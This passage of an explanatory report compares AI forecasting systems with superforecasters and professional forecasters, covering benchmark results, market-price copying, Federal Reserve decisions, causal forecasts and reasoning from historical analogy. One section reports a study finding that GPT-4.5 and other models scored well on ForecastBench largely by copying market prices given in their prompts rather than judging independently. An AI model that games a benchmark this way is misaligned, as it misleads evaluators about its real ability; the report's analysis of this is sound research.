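The institute described several systems as "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters based on a test of each system. The test produces a p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's entry. Researchers usually reject the assumption of equal accuracy only if the p-value is below 0.05, so the institute could not reject it for any of the four.

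A test with little data will often miss a real difference, so failing to reject equality does not prove equality. Suppose a coin lands heads six times in ten. A fair coin would land heads at least six times 38% of the time, so we can't reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair. But a coin that lands heads 70% of the time would get six or fewer heads 35% of the time, so we can't reject that hypothesis either. Ten tosses are too few to tell the two coins apart. Likewise, a p-value of 0.14 is compatible with both exact equality and a real human lead that the data are too noisy to confirm.

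To demonstrate equality, researchers would have to choose the largest difference they are willing to ignore, such as 0.01 on the Brier score, and then show that the whole range of plausible differences is smaller. The institute's p-values do not establish this. Its use of the word "likely" is still reasonable, because the measured gap had also shrunk a good deal since October 2025. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

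### FutureEval and its professional forecasters

The forecasting site Metaculus runs FutureEval, in which professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same new questions in the same season. This is a more direct comparison than one that relies on a chain of older models. Metaculus chooses its professionals, known as Pros, for their accuracy on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

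*FutureEval Spring Results* describes how the contest worked between January and April 2026. In total, 173 bots, including dozens run by Metaculus, forecast 297 questions that counted. Ten Pros answered a random third of these. The questions covered subjects from Tesla's deliveries to the price of petrol, and some required a number or a choice among several options. The Pros had three days for each question, while the bots had the last hour and a half. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying, but the Pros could see each other's forecasts and discuss them.

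Metaculus then compares two teams. The Pro team consists of all ten professionals, and the bot team of the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer. Choosing the bots on separate questions matters, because the ten best out of 173 on the shared questions would include some that had merely been lucky there. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team's head-to-head score on a question is

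100 × ln(bot team's probability for what happened ÷ Pro team's probability for what happened)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the bots give an event 60%, the Pros give it 75%, and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or about −22. If it does not happen, the bots gave the true outcome 40% and the Pros gave it 25%, so the bots score +47. An average of zero means that the teams did equally well.

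The spring report and its successor, Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (published on 1 December 2026), give these averages:

| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20.03 means that, on a typical yes-or-no question, the bots gave the true outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did (for example, 57% instead of 70%). At −1.25, the difference is about 1%. The bots showed no sign of catching up during the first four seasons, then closed most of the gap within a year.

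The 95% confidence interval for spring 2026 runs from −4.87 to 2.37. This is more informative than the p-value of 0.247 because it shows how large a lead the Pros could plausibly have had. The spring result is consistent with a true gap of 3 points, but it would be very unlikely if the true gap were 9 points, the smallest average gap in any of the first four seasons. The report warns against calling the season a tie. The Pros scored higher on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins.

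In summer the p-value was 0.935, meaning that if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points in either direction 93.5% of the time. It does not mean that the teams are 93.5% certain to be equal. The gap and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6.6 to 6.1. The average difference was closer to zero in summer than in spring, but the summer estimate was less precise. Wilson also reports that the change between the two seasons was well within the range of chance (p = 0.784).

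Individual Pros still did better than individual bots. When Metaculus ranked everyone together, Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring and six of the top ten, including the first four, in summer. The ranking uses total score, which penalises anyone who leaves questions unanswered. In spring, the bot Preseen-Chestnut had the fifth-highest average score among the top 20 but finished 15th, having answered 71 of the 99 questions. The ranking is also less reliable than the team comparison because, with so many individuals, some will rank too high or too low by luck.

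The bot and human teams are level even though the best individual forecasters are people. One likely reason is that combining forecasts helps the bots more. The best spring bot scored −4.51 alone against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The Pros could already see each other's forecasts, so each of them had some of the benefit of teamwork before Metaculus took the median. Adding weaker bots doesn't help, however. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08.

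The improvement since 2025 seems to come from both better models and better scaffolds. Metaculus runs its own bots with one standard prompt. In spring 2026 it compared eight models at two levels of reasoning effort, and all eight did better at the higher level. A simple bot of this kind, using OpenAI's o3 model, came second out of 96 in Q2 2025, but the best of them finished 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. Other bot makers had found ways to get more out of the models, and seven of the ten most successful were hobbyists.

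### The Metaculus Cup

Bots have had more striking results in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to anyone. In June 2025 the best bot came 25th. That summer a bot from the company Mantic came eighth out of 549, according to *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025), an article reposted by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours. Ben Wilson of Metaculus cautioned in the article that the contest had only 60 questions and that most entrants were amateurs.

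In the spring 2026 Cup, people came first and second, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that luck plays a large part in a contest of about fifty questions. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still under way, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of two people with 621 and 588, and bots held five of the top ten places. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

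The summer standings come from *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close and attributes much of their success to the amount of research they can do. Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic from files on the Ethiopian electoral board's website for one question, and followed Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travels for another. De Neufville nevertheless compares the Cup results to exhibition matches.

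A high place among hundreds of entrants can also be misleading, because many of them answer only a few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, describes a standard Metaculus bot that came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. Only 54 entrants had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and among those the bot was also 33rd, in the bottom half. The Cup shows that the best bots can compete with committed human forecasters, but FutureEval is better evidence of whether they are equally accurate, because it has selected professionals and more questions.

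### The dispute over the human baseline

Good Judgment responded to the July announcement with *Not So Fast*, which objects that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with superforecasters' results from a single exercise two years earlier. The institute lists the same problem first among its caveats and adds that its statistical extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. The statistical models that connect 2024 with 2026 could make new AI systems look too good or too bad. Superforecasters may also have become more accurate since 2024 by using AI for research.

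Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone and did little updating, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts as news arrives. The randomised experiments in the Good Judgment Project support the point about teamwork. But the baseline is the median of many superforecasters' forecasts, and a median is usually more accurate than most of the forecasts that go into it. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* argued in 2025 that it was unfair to AI to compare a single model with a crowd. Cassi's system now combines several models, so that objection is much weaker.

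FutureEval partly tests the teamwork objection. Its Pros had three days to read each other's forecasts, discuss them and change their minds, and they still had no clear lead over the bots in 2026. Isolation in the 2024 exercise is therefore unlikely to fully explain AI's success. But three days is short, and a client who asks about a possible war may want forecasts that are updated over many months. Neither contest tests how well people and AI systems do that.

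ForecastBench's choice of questions is harder to defend. Good Judgment takes its own topics from decision-makers, and considers many of ForecastBench's market questions to be effectively dataset questions. Its examples are whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports databases and climate records provide much of the information needed to answer these. An AI system that can search many such records quickly has an advantage on these questions that it might not have on questions about a new diplomatic crisis.

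Superforecasters raised similar doubts in a survey the institute published in February 2026. Their median prediction was that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes several who thought beating it would not mean much. One pointed out that with enough attempts, some AI system would eventually pass the mark by chance. This is a risk on a leaderboard with more than 500 entries, and the p-value for the best entry does not remove it. FutureEval reduces the risk by using separate questions to choose its bot team.

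Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome, since its clients have less reason to pay for superforecasters if software is equally accurate. Cassi, Mantic and Preseen have the opposite interest. Good Judgment reports that language models have not matched superforecasters in its client work, but admits that the sample is small. Its criticisms of the 2024 baseline do not rest on its word alone, because the institute has published the same facts about how it collected the data. But one of Good Judgment's arguments is out of date. In July it cited Metaculus as reporting that Pros had won every quarterly competition "by a large margin", and the spring results, published in September, ended that run.

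The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had not announced any results by early December. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (19 November 2026), Scott Alexander, who had recently spoken to people at the institute, wrote that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. This is a stronger claim than the institute made, and he still cited the July comparison for ForecastBench. A new round would test people and current AI systems on the same questions, making it unnecessary to extrapolate from 2024. Good Judgment instead wants a continuing contest with questions from decision-makers, longer time horizons and forecasts that both sides can update.

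## Whether forecasting scores show independent judgment

A good forecasting score shows that a system's probabilities were close to what happened, but not how the system arrived at them. It may have weighed the evidence itself or looked up someone else's forecast. Such forecasts are easy to find for many questions, because prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi let people trade contracts on future events. If a contract costs 40 cents today and pays $1 if an event happens, its price implies a probability of about 40%.

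Market prices and other crowd forecasts are usually good. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, although forecasts on some highly consequential subjects were systematically biased.

### How copying earns a good score

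Suppose two forecasters answer three questions. One repeats the market price each time, while the other never sees the price and works only from the news.

| Question | Market price (copier's forecast) | Did it happen? | Copier's Brier score | Independent forecast | Independent forecaster's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank cut rates in March? | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
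| Will the two countries sign a ceasefire by June? | 20% | No | 0.04 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Will the finance minister resign this year? | 40% | Yes | 0.36 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.137 | | 0.137 |

The copier and the independent forecaster would tie on a leaderboard, but only the independent forecaster helps someone who already knows the prices. The copier's forecasts are the same as the prices, so averaging the two changes nothing. Averaging the independent forecasts with the prices gives 80%, 30% and 50%, for a score of 0.127, which is better than the score of either one alone.

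Three questions are too few to tell insight from luck, and a forecaster who departs from a good market price risks a worse score. If the true chance of the minister resigning is 40%, a forecast of 60% has an average penalty (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.04 higher than a forecast of 40%. A system that knows less than the market therefore scores best, on average, by copying the market price.

Bastani and colleagues found that several language models copied the market's forecast on ForecastBench, where prompts for the tournament leaderboard include it. GPT-4.5 led the other models on market questions, even though newer models had entered. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, where 1 would be a perfect match. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and typically differed from it by half a percentage point. A high correlation alone wouldn't prove copying, because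 two well-informed forecasters often agree, but 26 exact matches are hard to explain otherwise. The prices in the prompt were usually ten days old, so GPT-4.5 wasn't even copying the best available number.

### How much AI systems add to the price

In August 2026, *The Copier Line* extended the question to the rest of the leaderboard by comparing 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI entries, with the market. No forecaster beat the market after a correction for multiple tests, and 442 did significantly worse. Without the correction, about 13 of the 527 would appear to beat the market by chance at the usual significance threshold, even if all of them were exactly as accurate as the market.

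*The Copier Line* presents this as a failure to beat the price that forecasters were given, but it compares them with a later price. ForecastBench gives forecasters the price from the day it assembles the questions and scores them against the price on the day forecasts are due, ten days later. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843 for the earlier one. A forecaster that copied the earlier price perfectly would therefore lose to the market and, with enough questions, be counted among the 442. Some of the 442 may also never have seen a price, because ForecastBench runs its own models both with and without one. For both reasons, the number of forecasters that lost to the market is little evidence of whether they copied the price.

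It is more informative that no forecaster significantly beat the newer price after the correction, although two came close. Cassi's system beat it by 0.022 on the Brier score (uncorrected p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median beat it by 0.017 (uncorrected p = 0.017). The author argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard since 2024. But Cassi's system attracted attention by topping the same leaderboard, so it was selected for its results and its uncorrected p-value overstates the evidence.

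Submitting the older market price unchanged would have earned 70.9 on the Brier Index, where higher is better. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, so neither could have earned its score just by copying that price. But Cassi's system could have looked up newer prices, and submitting those would have earned 72.3. The superforecasters also saw market prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

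Weaker systems depend on the price much more. ForecastBench's own models scored about 51.5 without it, barely better than an uninformed guess, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored higher still by repeating the price exactly. The 51.5 partly reflects the models' lack of access to news, so it understates what a model can do with search.

A better test is whether a forecast improves a prediction that already uses the market price. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Vaticinus Research (2026) fitted one statistical model that used only the price and another that also used the forecaster's probability, then compared the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes. Across 370,972 forecasts from 25 rounds of ForecastBench, adding language models' forecasts raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1%, for example from 70% to 70.07%. Adding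 superforecasters' forecasts raised it by about 9%, or from 70% to nearly 77%. Language models released in 2026 added no more than those from 2024.

The human figure comes from 23 superforecasters answering 56 questions in a single round, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Most of the AI entries were models with simple prompts rather than systems built for research. Outside entries that did their own research added slightly more, but Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting software, considers that result fragile.

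*AIA Forecaster* offers evidence that a research system can add something. A team at Bridgewater AIA Labs built the system in stages:

1. Several AI agents separately search the news, choosing each query in light of what they have already found, and each gives a probability.
2. A supervising agent looks for disagreements between them and runs more searches to settle the facts.
3. A statistical correction moves the combined forecast away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge. They may say 60% when the evidence supports 85%.

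For the second stage, the team tried simply asking a model to read all the forecasts and choose a final number. The result was worse than the plain average because the model gave too much weight to outliers.

On 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, the system was slightly less accurate than the market, but the two combined were more accurate than the market alone, as in the invented example above. Copying the market could not have produced that improvement, but leaked news from after the forecast date could have, since most of the questions were about past events. The team built a filter to find such leaks and ran a small test on markets that were still open, where the system was about as accurate as the market. That test was too small to be conclusive, but the result on past questions is still the best published evidence that an AI system's forecasts can contain information missing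 from the market price.

Trading profits would be even better evidence, because a trader can't expect to profit by agreeing with the market price. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. If so, the system must have disagreed with the market and been right. But an AI system can check hundreds of markets faster than any person and trade in only a few neglected ones, while a benchmark requires an answer to every question. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because the easy money was gone. Such reports also come mostly from traders who made money.

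Forecasters may have little room to improve on prices in the most closely watched markets. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance accounts for most of the remaining error. If they are right, a careful forecaster and one that copies the market price will often get similar scores.

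### The Federal Reserve test

The Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions are a demanding test of whether a forecaster can improve on the market price, because large sums depend on predicting them. The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls to exclude later information. According to Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, the AI system did as well as the market but no better. Harford, a columnist at the newspaper, confirms this.

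The system's written explanations suggest why. It "relied heavily on market-based trackers" before the April 2026 meeting and also started from market probabilities before the September 2025 meeting. The newspaper concluded that it "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs". Starting from the market is sensible, and a good human adviser would probably do the same. The criticism is that the system found no reason to depart from it that proved correct.

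Superforecasters seem to have found reasons to disagree with markets. According to Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, a Financial Times analysis found them 30% more accurate on average than futures markets at predicting the Federal Reserve's decisions in 2024 and 2025. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung towards expecting the Federal Reserve to stop raising rates. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, since the Federal Reserve had given no sign of stopping, and it did raise rates again. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* also finds that superforecasters beat Polymarket over 25 meetings of four central banks.

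Good Judgment also points to September 2025, when superforecasters were 100% sure of a cut, the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was at first below 90%. This example is much weaker because a market at 92% would have had a Brier score of 0.0064 when the cut came, which left almost no room for improvement. If the true chance was 95%, a forecast of 100% was overconfident, even though it would get a perfect score 19 times out of 20.

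The Federal Reserve holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the newspaper's test covered only about 14 decisions. Markets also get most of them right. *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reports a study that found Kalshi more accurate than professional forecasters. When the market's favourite outcome keeps happening, a rival forecaster can outscore the market only by being more confident or by being right earlier. The test therefore shows that the AI system added nothing measurable on these decisions, but it is too small to show that the system never could. The superforecasters' longer record suggests there was at least something to add.

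### Conditional and causal forecasts

Predicting the Federal Reserve's next decision also differs from advising the Fed. An adviser has to say what would happen under each option. Forecasters can approach this with a conditional forecast, the probability of one event if another happens, such as a recession if the Fed cuts rates. But the decision-maker usually wants a causal forecast of how much the cut itself would change the chance of a recession.

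The two can point in opposite directions. Suppose that in 50 of 100 equally likely futures, the economy is already weak and the Federal Reserve usually cuts interest rates. In the other 50, the economy is strong and the Fed usually leaves rates unchanged.

| State of the economy | Futures with a cut | Recessions after a cut | Futures without a cut | Recessions without a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
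| Weak | 40 | 16 (40%) | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| Strong | 10 | 1 (10%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| All | 50 | 17 (34%) | 50 | 13 (26%) |

A perfect conditional forecaster would report a 34% chance of recession if the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates and 26% if it does not. An official who took these figures as advice would decide against a cut. But a cut lowers the risk by ten percentage points in both a weak and a strong economy. Always cutting would lead to a recession in 25% of futures, and never cutting would lead to one in 35%. The conditional forecast is accurate but misleading as advice, because a cut is a sign that the economy is weak.

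Wording a prediction market's question more carefully can't fix this. A conditional market refunds all bets if its condition fails, so traders are paid only for what happens if the cut takes place. If it does, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. An AI system can answer the causal question if asked directly, but there is no outcome to score its answer against.

Researchers have measured AI much less on conditional questions than on ordinary forecasts. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around November 2025, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. They seemed partly to misunderstand what a condition was. The experts Alexander spoke to thought that AI had since improved but was still worse than the best superforecasters, and they would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average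 smart person. These are opinions about current systems, but the institute expected results from a new benchmark within a few months.

One proposed way to get causal forecasts is to ask for many conditional ones. In the example above, a forecaster who compares cuts with no cuts separately for weak and strong economies gets the right answer of ten points. Real decisions depend on more than one such factor. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to forecast but manageable for an AI system. The method works only if the list includes everything that influences both the decision and the result. A forecaster who leaves out the state of the economy will get the misleading 34% and 26% again, however many other factors are on the list. At least one company sells something similar, but Alexander found no studies of how well it works.

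The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization* in which players build up rival societies. Unlike in the real world, researchers can save a game just before a choice, such as whether to attack a neighbour, and play on many times with the attack and many times without it. If the society survives in 60% of the games where it attacks and 75% of those where it doesn't, attacking lowered its chance of survival by 15 percentage points. The researchers can then check an AI system's prediction against this measured effect. They can also compare the system's ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts of the same games.

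Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting the world, so the absolute scores will not transfer, but the institute's researchers hope that the differences between scores will. If a system is much worse at causal than at ordinary forecasts in *Freeciv*, it may be similarly worse in real policy. This assumption is plausible but doubtful in some cases, because the game's rules are fixed and written down, while economists still dispute how interest rates affect employment. A system could learn the causes in *Freeciv* from the manual and still be unable to work them out in an economy. By November 2026 the institute had described the method but had no results to report, so there was least evidence about causal forecasting, the ability most useful to a decision-maker.

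### Forecasts of AI progress

Skilled forecasters have done noticeably worse than usual at predicting the progress of AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts for the end of 2026, from a March 2025 article, were also too slow, although many readers had accused the article of repeating AI companies' hype.

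Earlier and later forecasts show the same pattern. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. In summer 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. Alexander lists this among their failures. AI's progress in forecasting itself also surprised some forecasters. De Neufville had been doubtful, partly because language models seemed poor at producing new insights until they began solving open mathematical problems.

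Some forecasts were much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median survey forecasts of benchmark scores at the end of 2025 with the actual results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The one large miss was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. People can also overestimate progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that they had helped to write. They estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

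Some of the experts Alexander consulted doubt that the misses need explaining. Events with a 5% chance do happen, and the misses are not independent. If AI as a whole improves faster than expected, forecasts about mathematics, programming and company revenue will all be too low, so twenty misses may amount to little more than one large mistake. This is a fair objection to counting the misses separately, but it is less convincing when forecasters have had several years to notice the mistake and correct it.

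Another explanation is that AI is a bad subject for forecasting because its most important questions are hard to define. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) points out that forecasting works best with clear definitions, which take a lot of work to write in AI. A set of overlapping questions can capture a vague idea such as human-level AI better than one question can, but it takes more work and is dull to answer. Vague definitions would explain confusion about what counts as human-level AI, but not why people's forecasts for the Mathematical Olympiad were too low, since a gold medal was clearly defined.

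Superforecasters' usual methods may also work poorly for forecasting AI. Starting from how often something has happened before works well for wars and elections, which change slowly, but AI systems improve so much each year that their past failures are a poor guide to what they will do next. Specialists know more about what is coming, which fits Todd's finding that AI experts did better than superforecasters, the reverse of what Tetlock would have expected from his study of political experts. Yet the specialists also underestimated how fast AI would improve, so knowing the field isn't enough to forecast it well.

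AI forecasters made the same mistake as people in the 5% forecast about the Millennium Problems. They may have copied human opinion or reasoned independently from the same misleading history. A forecasting score can't distinguish these explanations, but researchers could do so by giving the same system the evidence with and without human forecasts and checking whether its answer changes.

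## Reasoning from historical analogy

Past frequencies are useful only when there are many comparable cases. When there are few, people usually reason from one or two of them, as the Federal Reserve did in 2021 when it chose between the 1970s and the years after the Second World War as a guide to inflation. Choosing takes judgment because every past event resembles the present in some respects and differs from it in others.

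### What makes an analogy good

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed the standard account of analogy, structure-mapping theory, in 1983. According to Gentner, a good analogy matches the relations between objects, above all causal relations, rather than the objects themselves. Teachers compare an atom to the solar system because in both a small body revolves around a larger one that attracts it, even though an electron looks nothing like a planet. If one thing caused another in a past case, its counterpart in the present may have a similar effect. When two situations share only objects, such as two wars in hot countries, the likeness is superficial and doesn't support this inference.

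The relations also have to be of the same kind. Gentner and Markman (2005) compare "Mary hugged John because she loves him" with "Fred heated the sandwich before he ate it". Each sentence uses a connecting word to join two statements about the same two entities, so diagrams of the sentences would have the same shape. But "because" expresses a cause and "before" only an order in time, so on Gentner's theory the sentences are not analogous.

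Officials facing inflation in 2021 could compare it with the 1970s or with the years after the Second World War. Energy and food prices were rising in 2021 as they had in the 1970s, but that likeness is superficial. In the usual account of the 1970s, people came to expect inflation and built it into wages and prices, which kept it going after the original shock had passed. After the war, shortages and pent-up demand pushed prices up, and inflation fell once supply recovered. An official choosing between the two comparisons should therefore have asked whether people had begun to expect lasting inflation. Economists still disagree about which comparison was better, because inflation fell after supply had recovered and the Federal Reserve had raised rates sharply, and either could explain the fall.

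Psychologists divide this kind of reasoning into steps. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* (Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam, 2026) describes three: retrieval brings possible analogies to mind, mapping compares each one with the present problem, and matching selects the best. The paper gives the example of a drone maker that plans to charge customers by the flight hour instead of selling them drones. Razors and blades come to mind first, since both businesses involve a durable product and repeated payments. But a razor company profits from its blades, while the drone maker would have to pay for maintenance and spare parts itself. Rolls-Royce is a better match, because it keeps ownership of its jet engines and charges for the hours they run.

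### The swine flu decision of 1976

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught the uses of history to officials at Harvard, turned these ideas into a method in their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*. Before considering any analogy, decision-makers list what they know about the present situation, what is unclear, and what they merely presume. Then they list the likenesses and differences between the present and each past case that comes to mind. They start with the present because someone already thinking about a particular past event easily mistakes a presumption for a fact.

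One of their main cases is the American response to swine flu in 1976. That February, a young soldier died of flu at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Laboratories identified a swine virus that scientists believed was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which had killed more than half a million Americans. In March, on the advice of health officials, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. No pandemic followed, and in December, after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, the government halted the campaign because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis.

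Applied to the position in March, the first part of the method gives a list like this:

| Category | Entries |
|---|---|
| Known | One soldier had died. Other soldiers had caught the virus from each other. Most people under 50 had no antibodies against it. |
| Unclear | Whether the virus was spreading anywhere else. How severe the illness would be in most people. |
| Presumed | Flu pandemics come roughly once a decade, so another was due. A relative of the 1918 virus would be similarly deadly. |

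The 1976 outbreak had striking similarities to 1918. A virus related to the 1918 strain had spread among young soldiers in a crowded camp and killed one who had been healthy. But most of the infected soldiers had recovered easily, and nobody had found an outbreak anywhere else. Doctors in 1976 also had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that caused many of the deaths in 1918, and manufacturers could make a vaccine. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 were much milder than the one in 1918, and in both the vaccine arrived too late to help many people. Those pandemics were a reason to make a vaccine early, but not to vaccinate everyone before the disease had reappeared.

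Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the government's advisory committee, asked what evidence would persuade the others to stockpile the vaccine instead of using it. Neustadt and May recommend asking "Alexander's question" about any major decision, which is what new facts, by what date, would change your mind. The officials had not agreed on an answer, so they barely changed the plan as months passed without an outbreak.

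The absence of a pandemic doesn't prove that the decision was wrong. If the chance of a pandemic had been 10%, a well-judged precaution would have looked unnecessary nine times out of ten. The stronger criticism, which an observer could have made in March, is that officials treated making the vaccine and giving it to everyone as a single decision. Even so, Neustadt and May chose this case knowing how it ended, and hindsight makes it easier to see which differences from 1918 mattered.

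### Why leaders choose poor analogies

Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, suggests that politicians use history to support their positions rather than to understand the issue. If leaders decide first and find an analogy afterwards, we can learn little about their judgment from a poor choice of analogy.

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong argues that analogies shape decisions in addition to justifying them. The book's main case is the American decision to fight in Vietnam in 1965. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers compared Vietnam with the Korean War in private meetings as well as in speeches. The comparison also explains the form the intervention took, which a wish to justify the war would not. China had entered the Korean War when American troops approached its border, so advisers with this in mind preferred gradual escalation to an all-out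 attack on North Vietnam.

Khong argues that an analogy shapes several judgments at once. Comparing Vietnam with Korea made the war look like an invasion of the South by a communist North, made the stakes seem higher, and suggested that intervention would work but that China might enter the war. George Ball, a senior diplomat, objected that South Korea had a stable government and had faced an open invasion, whereas South Vietnam's government was weak and many of its enemies were its own citizens. He preferred a comparison with France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954, but his objection had little effect. Khong explains this with psychological findings that people recall cases that superficially resemble the present, then interpret new evidence to fit them.

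Bearman, Ball and Ormerod note that people in experiments rarely apply the solution of one problem to another without a hint, but experts at work use analogies often and without prompting. Johnson's advisers likewise had plenty of analogies, but they had difficulty choosing among them and recognising where the chosen one stopped applying.

### Scoring analogies by outcomes

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong made the main attempt to score analogies against what happened next. They used eight real conflicts, including a dispute over river water between neighbouring countries, a nurses' pay dispute, artists occupying a gallery, and professional footballers threatening to strike. Participants read a disguised description of a conflict and chose from a list of decisions the parties might have made.

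Experts who relied on unaided judgment were poor at forecasting decisions in conflicts. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices and found little difference in accuracy. The experts were right less often when they felt sure of a forecast (28%) than when they did not (41%), according to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*.

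Green's *Structured analogies in forecasting* describes a structured version in which experts list as many similar past cases as they can, rate how similar each one is (from 0 to 10 in the experiments), and match each case's ending to a possible outcome of the present conflict. An administrator then derives the forecast, normally from the case with the highest rating. Suppose an expert on the water dispute recalls one quarrel over a dam, rated 7, that ended in a negotiated release of water, and another, rated 4, that ended in an air strike. The forecast is a negotiated release, even if the expert instinctively expects war.

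Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, report that experts' forecasts were right 32% of the time when unaided, little better than chance, and 46% of the time when they used structured analogies. Accuracy reached 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working with others did not improve accuracy.

The experiment was small, with roughly 60 forecasts made with the structured method and 100 without it. If the forecasts were independent and the method had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 8% of the time. The 60% is also hard to interpret because people who have lived through a similar conflict may forecast better by any method. Analogies may also not be the best tool for such conflicts. INFORMS mentions a study in which having people act out the parties' roles cut forecasting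 errors by 47%.

The method is useful as a test of judgment because someone who picks misleading cases loses marks, however persuasive their explanation. But a single similarity rating may not show that a comparison is superficial, and an expert gets no credit for noticing that even the best case differs in an important way.

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested a much simpler version on language models in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They tried 38 prompts on four models with 100 ForecastBench questions. The prompt that asked for reasoning by analogy improved the Brier score by 0.002, which is indistinguishable from no effect (p = 0.81). But the models date from 2024, and many of the questions offered little scope for analogy, such as whether a French weather station would be warmer in a week's time.

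Models can also rely too heavily on past patterns. FutureSearch's *Bad forecasts from frontier agents* describes a question about European sanctions on Iran, which the EU had amended every two or three months during 2025. An agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 95% probability that the pattern would continue. FutureSearch lists this among forecasts that failed because the agent missed a change in circumstances. This is a single example, chosen because the forecast was wrong, but Neustadt and May's list of differences is meant to prevent this mistake.

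### Finding an analogy and choosing one

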